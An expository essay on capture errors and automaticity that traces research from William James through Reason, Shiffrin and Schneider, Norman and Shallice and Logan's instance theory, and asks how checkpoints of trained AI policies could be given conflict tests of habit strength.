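# Skill, Automaticity and Capture Errors in People and Trained AI Systems

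## What capture errors are and what practice could change about them

A capture error is a slip in which a well-practised routine replaces the action a person intended, usually because the two begin the same way or share a cue. People acquire routines by practising, so the practice that eliminates a beginner's errors may also make capture errors more likely. Psychologists have long debated how far this is true, and the question now applies to AI systems as well, since they also acquire their behaviour through long training.

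Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, gives an example from his own commute. He leaves the university by car, intending to stop at the fish store. The route there is almost the same as his route home, but the two split at one turn. He misses the turn while chatting to a passenger or listening to the radio, and finds himself "home, fishless".

For most of that drive he does nothing wrong, because the two trips share their first part. The trip home is far more familiar, though, and Norman thought that a driver holds the fish-store trip in mind only as a deviation from the usual route. He has to remember the deviation at one particular junction, and this time he doesn't. The error would be much less likely if any of these circumstances were different. If the store lay in the opposite direction, he would have to choose at the car park exit, with the intention still fresh. If he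 bought fish every evening, the fish trip would be a routine too. If he happened to be thinking about dinner at the junction, he would probably turn.

The shared beginning can also be a run of numbers. One person in Norman's collection, who had recently played cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". The psychologist James Reason, whom Norman quotes, held that a sequence intrudes more readily the more often and the more recently a person has run it. Recency complicates this account because a game of cards last night can have some of the effect of years of habit. Some writers use the term "capture error" more broadly, though only capture by practised behaviour bears on skill. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, for example, includes cases where the intruding behaviour is merely more salient, such as opening a browser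 to pay a bill and answering email instead.

Capture errors are only some of the slips people make. In *Oops! I Did it Again*, Mylopoulos (2021) cites diary studies, in which people record their own errors, where "habit intrusions" made up to 40 per cent of slips. Someone who pours orange juice on their cereal because the carton is next to the milk has slipped, but not necessarily because a stronger routine took over. So a finding that experts slip more often would not show that they make more capture errors.

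### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason sorted errors by whether the fault lay in the plan or in carrying it out. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019) gives an example of each type from hospital prescribing.

A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended, although the plan was sound. For example, a doctor writing a discharge prescription puts milligrams for a drug that should be in micrograms, because she has been listing other drugs in milligrams. A lapse is an omission, typically a failure of memory, as when she forgets to check the drug chart for a penicillin allergy before prescribing an antibiotic.

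In a mistake, the doctor does what she meant to do, but the plan is wrong. The mistake is rule-based if she misapplies a rule she knows. For example, she prescribes the regular dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, without taking the patient's kidney function into account. The mistake is knowledge-based if she has no rule to apply and reasons wrongly, or doesn't know something she needs to know. For example, she starts a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, without a loading dose (a larger first dose) because she doesn't know the treatment requires one.

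The enoxaparin case looks a lot like a capture error, because a response made familiar by experience turns up where it doesn't belong. The difference lies in the intention. The doctor means to give the regular dose when she signs, whereas Norman still means to go to the fish store when he is at the junction. Toner, Montero and Moran (2015) point out in *The perils of automaticity* that Reason described misapplied rules as failures of expertise and separated them from errors that come from a lack of expertise. Practice could therefore contribute to some mistakes as well as slips, and a researcher who counts only slips will miss part of whatever harm practice does.

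Real incidents can be hard to fit to the definitions. Keers, Plácido and colleagues (2018), in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, interviewed an experienced nurse who gave a patient co-codamol, a painkiller that combines codeine with paracetamol, when the prescription was for codeine alone. The patient had taken co-codamol since his admission, and his prescription had only just changed. The nurse was busy and reached for the old drug. The researchers classed this as a slip, and it looks like a capture error. But she also said she "thought" that co-codamol was what he took, which sounds a little like a wrong belief guiding a deliberate act. In the same study, a newly qualified nurse gave an as-needed medicine too early because she didn't know how to count doses over 24 hours, which is plainly a knowledge-based mistake. Classifying errors like the first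 nurse's depends on what people remember of their own intentions, sometimes months later.

A slip is also, by definition, a failure at something the person already knows how to do. Mylopoulos gives the case of a novice gymnast who attempts her first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand. She has failed to do what she intended, but she hasn't slipped, because she doesn't yet know how to do a cartwheel. On this definition, beginners have fewer chances to slip than experts, which matters when comparing the two.

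The error types correspond to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out in 1983. In skill-based performance, a person forms an intention and the action then runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based performance, the person follows a stored procedure and can usually report it. In knowledge-based performance, no known rule applies, so the person states a goal, thinks up plans and tests them mentally or by trial and error. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes belong to the levels they are named after. Rasmussen warned that the levels work together and that the line between skill and rule is not sharp and shifts with training and attention. Moving up a level can also be hard. He quoted an operator from the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, who told Congress that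 the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

### The parts of automaticity

An action is automatic when practice has made it run quickly and with little attention once triggered. The term "automaticity" covers several features, and Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, advises writers to specify which ones they mean.

Speed means that the process takes little time. Low attention, which Moors calls efficiency, means that the process still works when the person has little attention to spare. Experimenters usually check this by adding a second task, such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens while driving a simulator or pressing keys. Triggering by a cue means that the situation can set off the process without the person having the goal of doing it. Difficulty of stopping means that the process goes ahead even when the person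 has the goal of preventing or interrupting it.

A learner wants the first two, but capture errors come mostly from the other two. If all four always arrived together, we could tell how prone someone was to capture errors just by timing them, and every gain in fluency would bring a matching rise in those errors. Moors reviews evidence that the four don't always arrive together. Haith and Krakauer (2018), in *The multiple effects of practice*, add that experimenters have rarely measured speed, effort and habit in the same study, so the assumption that they rise together is largely untested.

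Haith and Krakauer also offer a reason why the features might not occur together. They compare practice to caching, in which a computer stores an answer to avoid working it out again. Looking up a stored answer is fast and takes little effort, but the answer may be wrong if the task changes. A driver at a red light has to select the goal of stopping and then the foot movement that presses the brake. Practice could cache either step. If it caches only the first, she will keep stopping at red even after the law makes green the signal to stop, but she will have no trouble with a car whose pedals are swapped. If only the second step is cached, she will adapt easily to the new law, but the swapped pedals will be dangerous. Practice makes her faster in both cases, so whether her behavior counts as habitual depends on which change the experimenter tests.

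There is some evidence of such separation. Haith and Krakauer cite an experiment by Economides and colleagues in which practice let people carry on a second task without loss, while their choices in the first task stayed responsive to their goals. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* compared a laboratory test of action slips with a real-life procedure that used key covers and later switched them. Slips in the laboratory did not correlate significantly with a real-life measure built mainly on time, effort and mistakes. However, people who did worse in the laboratory reported or showed a larger rise in attention after the switch (a correlation of −0.39). This association is modest, and correlations across people can't show what practice does within one person, but the results fit poorly with the idea that automaticity is a single quantity that any measure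 will pick up.

### Three claims about practice

"Experts make more slips" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The share claim is that slips make up a larger fraction of experts' errors than of novices' errors. The incidents that Keers and colleagues list can be used for a small test. Nurses more than five years past qualification supplied seven of the 26 errors and near misses. The researchers could classify six of those, and all six were slips or lapses. Students and nurses in their first year supplied ten that the researchers could classify, and four of those were mistakes. The pattern fits the share claim if lapses count along with slips, but the numbers are tiny, the nurses volunteered, and each chose which incidents to talk about. Even a large and careful sample would not show whether experienced nurses slip more often,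 since the fraction also rises when mistakes become rarer and slips stay as frequent as before.

The rate claim is that experts slip more often than novices per opportunity to slip. Testing it requires counting opportunities as well as errors, such as doses given, prescriptions written or junctions passed. Alanazi and colleagues cite a finding that junior doctors have twice the prescribing error rate of consultants, the senior specialists in British hospitals. This doesn't refute the rate claim, because the figure covers errors of all types, and a consultant could make half as many errors overall while slipping more. If only routine acts can go wrong as slips, a fair comparison should also be limited to acts that are routine for both groups. Otherwise experts may seem to slip more only because more of what they do is routine.

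The strength claim is that more practice makes a routine more likely to prevail when it competes with the right action. It doesn't cover how often the two compete, so it can be true while the rate claim is false. A veteran driver's routine might be very hard to override, yet she might check at junctions so reliably that she seldom follows it by mistake.

Testing the strength claim requires a conflict test, which resembles the practised situation but requires a different response. Without a conflict, a test can't distinguish a strong routine from a flexible skill, because both produce the same correct response. Haith and Krakauer mention two everyday conflicts, a driver abroad who reaches for the gear stick and touches the door instead, and a typist using a foreign keyboard. In the laboratory, people learn to press a certain key for each of several symbols, and then the experimenter swaps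 the keys for some of the symbols.

The results of a conflict test depend heavily on how much time people have to respond. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, report that people who have practised the original keys for thousands of trials make errors only about 5 per cent of the time after a swap if they can respond at their own pace. They do tend to slow down, and when the experimenter forces them to respond very fast, the old response comes back. A self-paced test could therefore fail to detect a habit that practice had left.

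A proper test of the strength claim must also vary the amount of practice while holding the conflict and the time limit constant. Comparing experts with novices is not an adequate test, because the two groups also differ in knowledge, in judgement and perhaps in who chose to stay in the job. Practice is also not the same as skill. Du and colleagues note that an unskilled way of doing something can become habitual as easily as a skilled one. Typing with two fingers, for example, can become a habit after years of practice.

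### Policies, training and checkpoints

Some AI systems can face the same kind of test. A policy is the rule a system learns in training for choosing actions based on what it observes. For example, a chess program's policy chooses a move based on the position, and a robot's policy chooses arm movements based on camera images. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute an output from its input. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure.

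In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The system tries actions and receives rewards based on the outcomes, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more probable in similar situations. Haith and Krakauer compare habit to "model-free" reinforcement learning, which stores how valuable each action has proved instead of recalculating its value from a model of the world. The stored values are a kind of cache and, like habits, can be out of date when the task changes.

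A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to answer questions or carry out tasks. It can then serve as a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the text it produces, which may include commands to other software.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. Checkpoints make the strength claim easier to test, because a researcher can give the same conflict test to an early and a late checkpoint of one model. A typist can't be returned to her second week of practice for comparison. As long as the researcher keeps the model's weights fixed during testing, neither checkpoint learns from the test, so it can be repeated as often as necessary.

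Norman's missed turn has no exact counterpart here, because a policy has no wandering mind and no separate intention to forget at the junction. (Many language models contain a component called attention, but this is a calculation that weights some parts of the input more than others, and it doesn't wander.) Strictly speaking, then, such a system may not commit slips at all. Only the behavioural part of the strength claim remains: after more training on a routine, the policy is more likely to produce the routine action in a situation that resembles the training but calls for a different one. Something outside the policy, such as the instruction it received or the goal its designers had in mind, has to determine which action the situation calls for.

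A single failed conflict test would be weak evidence of a capture error. The policy may never have learned the other response, in which case its failure is more like a beginner's ignorance than an expert's habit. It would be much stronger evidence if an early checkpoint passed and a later one failed, since the policy had the ability and further training overrode it. The opposite result is also quite possible. More training can repeat the same few situations, or it can cover a wider range, including some in which the routine is wrong. A policy trained on that wider range may get better at departing from the routine the longer it trains.

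## 1890 to 1990: how practice came to be seen as a cause of error

People knew that a habit could be triggered at the wrong moment before there were any experiments on slips. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James presented this as a side effect of habit, which people can't do without. He wrote that habit "diminishes the conscious attention with which our acts are performed". He also quoted the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who suggested that if no act became easier with repetition, a man might spend a whole day dressing and undressing himself.

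James explained the saving with a chain of movements, A to G. A learner has to choose each movement over several wrong ones and check the result before going on. With repetition, the sensation of having made movement A comes to trigger B, the sensation of B triggers C, and so on. The person only has to decide to start, and can then think about something else. James gives the example of the conjuror Robert Houdin, who taught himself to read while juggling four balls. Thirty years later, having hardly touched the balls in between, he could still read while juggling three.

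The chain runs just as smoothly when the person wants to do something else. James asked who had never taken out his own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. He also described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Undressing for dinner begins the same way as undressing for the night, and the more usual ending follows. In his best example, James himself was back in Paris after ten years away and found himself in the street where he had gone to school for one winter. He began to daydream, and when he came to he was on the stairs of a house many streets away, where he had lived that winter.

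These are capture errors, though James didn't call them that. The Paris case is striking because the habit came from a single winter's practice and had lasted ten years without use. It may have helped that he had learned no newer route from that street. *‘Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!’* (Clark, 2010), a doctoral thesis on action slips, credits James with the point about attention but says he didn't go on to describe its effect on routine tasks. In fact, James gives examples of errors on the next page. He had no systematic evidence, though, and Clark is right that nobody made such errors the focus of a research programme until the 1970s.

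James's theory includes a version of the strength claim. He pictured a nerve current as water that deepens its channel a little each time it passes, which suggests that even the thousandth repetition adds something. His anecdotes can't be used to test this, since none compares people who have practised a lot with people who have practised less.

He also described a safeguard, but it doesn't catch capture errors. The sensations that guide a habitual action usually go unnoticed, but James thought that they draw attention at once if something goes wrong. A violinist whose bow starts to slip will feel it and tighten his grip. In a capture error, nothing feels wrong. Every step James took through Paris was a correct step on the way to his old apartment, so checking whether his movements were going as usual would not have revealed the mistake. He needed to compare them with what he now wanted,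 and that takes the attention that habit normally makes unnecessary.

### Larger habits, fewer decisions

A few years later William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter studied how telegraph operators learn Morse code. A learner's speed at receiving messages rose, plateaued for weeks, and then rose again. In papers of 1897 and 1899 they explained this by a hierarchy of habits. Beginners listen for letters, with practice they hear whole words, and the best operators take in phrases. The larger habits can't form until the smaller ones need little attention.

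Bryan and Harter wanted to explain speed, not error, but their theory changes what a routine is. James's chain links one movement to the next, whereas a skilled telegrapher has fused many small acts into a unit that he starts with a single decision. Researchers still describe typing this way. According to *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, a touch typist has an outer loop, which understands the language and passes on one word at a time, and an inner loop, which turns each word into keystrokes. If that is right, a skilled typist makes one choice where a beginner makes five or six. She therefore has fewer chances to choose wrongly, but also fewer natural points at which to stop and notice that she is typing the wrong word.

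### Old responses in a new cockpit

For much of the following century, researchers studied habit and thinking separately. Aviation was one exception. In 1967 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner relayed reports of pilots who had learned one cockpit's controls and then moved to another. In an emergency, some went back to the old movements, with catastrophic results. These reports were anecdotes, and a pilot in an emergency is also frightened and short of time, so it's hard to say how much practice contributed to the errors.

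Mannell and Duthie tried to produce the effect in a laboratory in 1975. In what they called "habit lag", an automatic response persists against the performer's intention after it has stopped being appropriate, and disrupts a complex movement. As Toner and colleagues describe the experiment, participants made motor responses to a televised display. The "automatized" group made a visual discrimination while repeatedly moving a lever, and the "nonautomatized" group made only the discrimination. The automatized group made substantially more errors, although they were trying to hold the old response back.

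Mannell and Duthie argued that the discrimination used up attention and left too little to suppress the lever habit. That fits the pilots, who seem to have managed the new cockpit well enough until something else took their attention. But the experiment is a weak test of the strength claim. It compares people who had the lever response with people who didn't, so it can show that a habit interferes, but not that more practice makes it interfere more. If one group had two responses to deal with and the other had one, some of the extra errors may also have come from doing two things at once.

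### Shiffrin and Schneider's reversals

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, used a much better method. They trained people for thousands of trials, recorded the habit as it formed, and then changed the task so that the habit was wrong.

The task was a visual search. Before each trial, the participant saw up to four target characters. Twenty displays then flashed by, each showing up to four characters for a fraction of a second. The participant had to report any target that appeared. The other characters were distractors.

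The important difference was whether characters kept their roles. Under consistent mapping, a target is never a distractor. For example, a person might look for digits among consonants on every trial. Under varied mapping, the letter D may be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People who had practised under varied mapping did worse with every character added to the list or the display, while under consistent mapping the number of characters made almost no difference. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people under varied mapping compare characters one by one, which they called controlled search. They concluded that under consistent mapping, targets come to draw attention without any search, which they called automatic detection.

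Practice alone doesn't produce the change. In another of their experiments, four people practised under varied mapping for 24 sessions of about an hour each, and by the last ten sessions they had stopped improving. When the experimenters then fixed the roles of the characters, detection rose above 90 per cent within four sessions. In a later review, *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin tie improvement to the number of consistent executions. A person can practise a task for many hours without acquiring any automatic response if nothing in the task always calls for the same response.

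For the first reversal experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider recruited four people who had never done the task and divided 18 consonants into two sets, one from the first half of the alphabet and the other from the second. Two participants looked for letters from the first set among letters from the second, and the other two did the opposite. Each display lasted 200 milliseconds. The participants caught just over half of the targets at the start and about 90 per cent after 1,500 trials. False alarms, in which they reported a target that wasn't there, fell from about 12 per cent to about 3. All four said they rehearsed the list of targets to themselves for roughly the first 600 trials, which took effort, and then gradually stopped and just glanced at it.

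After another 600 trials with faster displays, 2,100 in all, the experimenters returned to the original speed and swapped the two sets, so that the old targets became distractors and the old distractors became targets. They told the participants about the swap, but the participants' hit rate still dropped well below where it had started. The participants tried various methods and went back to rehearsing the list. They had originally needed about 900 trials to reach a hit rate of 90 per cent, and they now needed about 2,100.

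The most important result is the drop below the starting level. If the swap had only made the old practice useless, the participants should have performed like beginners. They did worse, so the old practice was hurting their performance. The slow recovery also suggests this, although Shiffrin and Schneider noted that it could come from having to unlearn their habit of attending to the old targets, from having learned to disregard the old distractors, or from both.

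The experimenters then repeated the reversal with people who had already done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier studies. These participants had always looked for digits among consonants or for consonants among digits, and now they had to do the opposite. All of them predicted it would make no difference. Before the reversal they detected both of two targets about 80 per cent of the time, and afterwards about 20 per cent. Over 12 blocks of 132 trials they improved very little, if at all. The experimenters then slowed the displays and ran 18 more blocks. Performance rose, but they found no appreciable return of automatic detection. They thought the participants had gone back to searching, helped by the obvious difference between digits and letters.

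The same people also did the task under varied mapping, where switching between digits and consonants had almost no effect. So they had struggled because they had to ignore what they had learned to look for, not because the material was new.

Another experiment tested this directly. Participants had to search one diagonal of a square display, under varied mapping, and ignore the other, where a character they had long practised as a target sometimes appeared. They found the current target 84 per cent of the time when the old target was absent, but only 62 per cent of the time when the two appeared together. Detection was 77 per cent when the old target came one display later, and hardly suffered when it came one display earlier. Ordinary characters from varied mapping did much less harm on the ignored diagonal. Even those on the participant's current list lowered detection in only one arrangement,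 by 11 percentage points.

### How good a test of the strength claim this was

These experiments are conflict tests, and the errors in them are closer to slips than to mistakes. The participants knew the new rule and were trying to follow it, but their earlier practice interfered.

These misses aren't quite capture errors, because the practised response didn't replace the intended one. In the diagonal experiment, participants didn't report the old target as if it were a current one. Their false alarm rate was 4 per cent when only an old target appeared, the same as when there was no target, old or current. The old target drew their attention for a moment, probably less than a fifth of a second, and they missed the current target. Practice had made the shift of attention hard to override, but participants could still withhold the response that used to follow it.

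The two reversal experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the amount of practice. After 2,100 trials of training, people recovered within 2,400 trials. After 20,000, they showed almost no recovery of automatic detection over some thirty blocks. Shiffrin and Schneider asked whether the harm would grow with overtraining, and they connected the slow relearning with the great amount of earlier practice. But one experiment used only letters, while the other used letters and digits. The displays lasted 200 milliseconds in one and 60 in the other, and the participants had different numbers of targets to look for. The 20,000 trials also included varied as well as consistent mapping.

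The 1977 results are strong evidence that consistent practice can leave people with a response they can't easily switch off, but only suggestive evidence that the problem keeps growing with practice. Shiffrin and Schneider conceded that their results didn't prove automatic detection was impossible to control, and mentioned unpublished findings by George Sperling that people had some control over it. They kept the word "automatic" although they thought it might be slightly inaccurate.

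### Reason's price of automatization

While Shiffrin and Schneider were measuring habits in the laboratory, James Reason was collecting errors from everyday life. In a first diary study, summarised by Clark, 35 people spent two weeks writing down every time they did something other than what they had intended. They reported 433 incidents, a little under one per person per day. In a second study, 63 people also recorded what they had meant to do, what they did instead, their mental and physical state, and their surroundings.

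Reason sorted these errors into four kinds: repeating a step, leaving one out, doing the right thing to the wrong object, and inserting an action that belonged somewhere else. Most capture errors are of the last kind, which he called intrusions. In all four, the action would have been acceptable in other circumstances, as when someone adds cream to the coffee of a guest who takes it black.

The slips occurred most often in activities that were highly practised and largely automatic. Reason described this work in *Actions Not as Planned: The Price of Automatization* (1979), and in a 1982 book he and Klara Mycielska called such errors "the price we pay" for being able to do so many complex things with so little conscious attention. James had made the same argument, and the diaries provided evidence for it. Leaving an action to run by itself saves attention but always carries some risk of these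 errors.

Reason thought attention to a routine was essential only at what he called critical decision points, where the same beginning can lead to different endings. Someone making coffee for a friend has to consider, after pouring it, whether the friend takes cream and then whether the sugar has already gone in. If she is thinking about something else at that moment, she may do what she does for herself. The turn Norman missed was another such point. A 2005 experiment by Botvinick and Bylsma, which Clark also describes, complicates this idea. People made fifty cups of coffee, and the experimenters sometimes interrupted them. Interruptions in the middle of a step were as disruptive as those at its end, close to a decision point. Botvinick and Bylsma concluded that people keep track of where they are throughout a task and can lose track at any point.

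Reason's account adds a cause of slips that the reversal experiments had left out. Practice might make a routine harder to override, as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants found, but it might also lead people to stop checking, since they can do the task without looking. Even a fairly weak routine would then take over because nothing opposed it. The laboratory participants failed despite trying as hard as they could, while most of Reason's diarists were probably not trying at all when they slipped. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice later built a model of action around this division between routines and supervision.

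The diaries can't show how much practice contributes to slips. Most of what people do in a day is well practised, so most of their slips would occur in practised activities even if practice had no effect on slipping. To find out whether it does, Reason would have needed to know how often people performed each activity without a slip, which error diaries don't record. The diaries also contain only the errors that people noticed. Clark writes that the likelihood of slips is "strongly correlated" with experience of a task, but gives no figure there. Jonsdottir and colleagues repeated the diary study in 2007 and found that older people reported fewer slips than younger ones. Age is a poor measure of practice, and older people may be slower and more careful, but this is not the result one would expect if every additional year of habit made people slip more.

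### Rasmussen's levels and *Human Error*

By the 1980s there was a good argument that practice exposes people to slips, but no agreed way to compare slips with the errors that practice removes. Rasmussen's three levels of performance provided a way to do this. As people learn a task, more of it moves from the knowledge-based level to the rule-based and skill-based levels, so the kinds of error they make should change too. Experts still reason from scratch when they meet something new, so knowledge-based errors should become a smaller share of their errors but not disappear.

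Reason combined this scheme with his own classification in *Human Error* (1990). He called correct performance and systematic error "two sides of the same cognitive balance sheet" (quoted by Toner and colleagues) because he thought the same mental processes produce both. Slips and lapses were most likely during heavily practised or routine actions, usually through inattention, when a person failed to make a necessary check. But Reason also described slips of overattention, in which someone checks on an automatic sequence at the wrong moment and disrupts it. Practised people therefore can't protect themselves just by attending more, because the timing matters too.

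Reason found that skill-based errors were the most numerous, making up the majority in the studies whose results he pooled, followed by rule-based mistakes and then knowledge-based mistakes. The order was different when he compared the number of errors with the opportunities for each type. People carry out an enormous number of routine actions and get nearly all of them right, whereas they seldom have to reason through a new problem but often get it wrong when they do.

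A made-up example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose a nurse gives 10,000 routine doses and makes 20 slips, and also meets 20 unfamiliar problems and gets five wrong. Slips are 80 per cent of her errors, even though she slips on only 0.2 per cent of the routine doses and gets 25 per cent of the unfamiliar problems wrong. Some years later she gives as many doses and makes as many slips, but she meets only four unfamiliar problems and gets one wrong. Slips are now 95 per cent of her errors, although her rate of slipping hasn't changed.

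Reason also wrote that people usually notice a slip fairly quickly, because the result differs from what they wanted. A person who carries out a bad plan correctly gets no such signal, and may need someone else to point out the mistake. He added that slips are easier for others to observe than lapses, which may be apparent only to the person who has them. Detection affects how much harm automatization does, since an error that a person catches within seconds does less harm than one that goes unnoticed. It also affects error counts, because a study that records only errors with consequences will leave out many slips that people corrected in time, while a diary will leave out mistakes that the writer never recognised.

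Reason held that the more skilled people are at a task, the more likely their errors are to be "strong but wrong", meaning that a familiar response appears where it doesn't fit. This is a wider version of the share claim, because it covers misapplied rules as well as slips. It doesn't include the rate claim, that experts slip more often per opportunity, and his view that routine errors are rare relative to the number of routine actions doesn't support that claim either. The pooled majority of skill-based errors doesn't confirm the share claim, because the pooled figures don't show whether the fraction is larger among experts than among novices.

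Reason called a frequently used response "strong" because he thought frequent use made it more available, and so more likely to occur when attention lapses or the situation is ambiguous. This would explain why experts' errors take the form they do. But the explanation was applied only to errors people had already made, and in 1990 the most direct experimental support for it still came from a handful of people searching for letters and digits on a screen.

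## The late 1980s: a model of how a practised routine outruns a check

Reason's description of a familiar response as "strong" doesn't explain how much strength each repetition adds or how a strong response can override a person's intention. Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action* (1980) explained how a routine could take control while a person meant to do something else. Logan's *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988) worked out how much faster a remembered response should become with practice. Together, the two theories give a definite prediction about capture errors, but it depends heavily on assumptions that may be false.

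### Competing routines and a slow supervisor

According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Norman and Shallice's report was so novel that they had trouble publishing it in a standard journal. It eventually appeared as a book chapter in 1986. Norman wanted to explain slips, while Shallice wanted to know what the frontal lobes do and why damage to them sometimes leads to bizarre behaviour.

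Norman and Shallice's model is made up of schemas, which are stored patterns for actions such as braking or driving to work. Each schema has a level of activation and takes control when that level passes a threshold. Its activation rises when a larger schema that contains it is running, so driving raises the activation of braking and steering. It also rises when the surroundings match the schema's trigger conditions, such as a red light. Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental processes lower each other's activation, so usually only one takes control. Norman and Shallice called this competition contention scheduling, and it can happen without deliberate attention.

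A second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, deals with plans, dangers, new tasks and habits that a person wants to resist. It can only add activation to one schema or take it away from another, and the competition between schemas still selects the action. The system is slow, and its influence stops when the person's attention shifts. One of the two men had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but took it anyway during a brief lapse of attention.

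This would explain Norman's missed turn. On the way to the fish store, the road would have activated the schema for driving home. The schema for the fish-store trip needed extra activation at the junction, but he was attending to something else. The error then continued because a selected schema keeps running until it reaches its goal or something blocks it or switches it off, even if its activation has fallen.

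With practice, a routine's threshold may fall, and its trigger conditions come to fit the usual situation more closely. Larger schemas also replace small ones and can hold control for longer without help. A habit with strong enough triggers can take control even while the person deliberately attends to something else. Norman and Shallice's example was the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of ink when the word printed in it names another colour.

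Studies of brain damage gave some support for separating the two mechanisms. Patients with frontal lobe damage who have learned to sort cards by one feature tend to go on doing so after the rule changes, even when the experimenter tells them they are wrong. Such patients can also be very distractible, which looks like the opposite problem. Norman and Shallice attributed both to a damaged supervisory system. Without it, a schema that is much more active than its rivals stays in control, and when several are about equally active, control passes easily from one to another. This explanation is neat but hard to test without knowing the activation levels beforehand. The 1980 report gives no numbers, so the original theory can't be used to predict whether a thousand repetitions of a routine make a capture error much more likely than a hundred do. Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model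 of the competition in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*.

### Logan's race between memories

Logan also begins with a capture error. Someone is driving a visiting scholar to a restaurant, becomes absorbed in conversation and arrives at the office instead. But most of Logan's paper is about speed. He proposed that a beginner works out each answer by a general method, which he called the algorithm, and that every attempt leaves a separate memory trace. When the same problem comes up again, attending to it retrieves old traces whether or not the person wants them. The traces race against one another and against the algorithm, and the first to finish can supply the response. Children, for example, first add by counting and later remember that three and four make seven.

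No single trace gets faster with practice. The gain comes from numbers, because retrieval times vary and the quickest of a hundred traces will usually beat the quickest of ten. To calculate the gain, suppose that the retrieval time of each trace follows a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves that can take the lopsided form typical of human response times. It has a scale *a*, which stretches or shrinks all the times, and a shape *c*. The chance that one trace is still unfinished at time *t* is

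exp[−(*t*/*a*)^*c*]

If the traces are independent, the chance that all *n* are unfinished is this number multiplied by itself *n* times:

exp[−*n*(*t*/*a*)^*c*]

This is the formula for a single trace with *a* replaced by *a* × *n*^(−1/*c*). The fastest of *n* traces therefore behaves like a single trace whose times are all multiplied by *n*^(−1/*c*). When *c* is 1, doubling the number of traces halves the time. When *c* is 2, halving the time takes four times as many traces, so a retrieval that takes one second with one trace takes half a second with four and a quarter of a second with 16.

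This produces the power law of practice:

response time = *A* + *B* × *n*^(−1/*c*)

Here *A* is roughly the time a person needs just to see the problem and press a key, and *B* is the part that practice can reduce. Psychologists had found such curves, with large gains at first and smaller ones later, in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Deriving the curve did little to set Logan's theory apart, since every serious rival theory had to produce it too. Logan also made a riskier prediction, that the standard deviation should fall with the same exponent as the mean, because if all the times shrink by the same factor, so does their spread.

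Logan argued that the result holds for any distribution of positive times once *n* is large, because the fastest time then approaches a Weibull distribution. This is true of many plausible distributions but not all of them, and lognormal times are one exception.

### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan needed a task that adults hadn't already memorised, and one he used was alphabet arithmetic. People judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each extra step typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Each participant practised 80 problems, made from ten letters and the numbers two to five, 72 times each over 12 sessions.

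For problems that added two, three or four, means and standard deviations fell together along power curves, roughly as the theory predicts. The problems with five didn't fit, because their learning curve broke at about the 24th presentation and then fell faster. Several participants reported that they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he used his own initials to remember G + 5 = L.

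In a 13th session, participants switched to the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised. By then the size of the number had almost stopped affecting their speed, but with the new letters each counting step again added about 400 milliseconds. They had learned particular answers rather than how to count faster. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading* reports a similar pattern in 137 children doing a paper-and-pencil task. Their speed improved along a power curve over 20 repetitions, and new items slowed them almost to where they had started.

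Other psychologists dispute that calculation and memory race each other. Timothy Rickard found, with similar made-up arithmetic, that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to a problem. The power law did not fit his data as a whole, but it did fit calculating and remembering separately. He argued that people use only one strategy at a time. If he is right, practice still makes people rely more on memory, but a routine takes over when they select the wrong strategy, not when it wins a race. Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues go further in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, arguing that solution times fit counting better than memory.

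Alphabet arithmetic also did not test conflict, because counting and memory gave the same answer to every practised problem, and the new letters had no old answers that could intrude. The best conflict tests of the time were Shiffrin and Schneider's reversals, but Logan thought those involved the tendency of old targets to attract attention, which his theory left out. His experiments link practice to speed, but they did not test whether speed leads to capture.

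### A routine against a check

A simplified example, which isn't Logan's and uses invented numbers, can show that step. Suppose the practised response is now wrong. Its traces race as before, but against a check, the process of noticing that the situation is different and settling on the right action. The person acts correctly if the check finishes first, but carries out the routine if a trace does.

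Let all the times be exponential, which is the Weibull distribution with *c* = 1. Each process then has a constant rate, and its average time is one divided by that rate. A single trace has a rate of 0.02 per second, so it would take 50 seconds on average. The check has a rate of 2 per second and takes half a second. The rates of independent traces add up, so *n* traces have a combined rate of 0.02*n*. The chance that one exponential process beats another is its share of the total rate:

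P(routine first) = 0.02*n* / (0.02*n* + 2)

Logan derived a formula of the same form for the race between memory and the algorithm. Here the formula puts the routine's chance of finishing before the check at about 9 per cent after 10 practice trials, 50 per cent after 100 and 91 per cent after 1,000. By then the check works as well as it did at the start, but the routine usually finishes first because it takes only a twentieth of a second on average.

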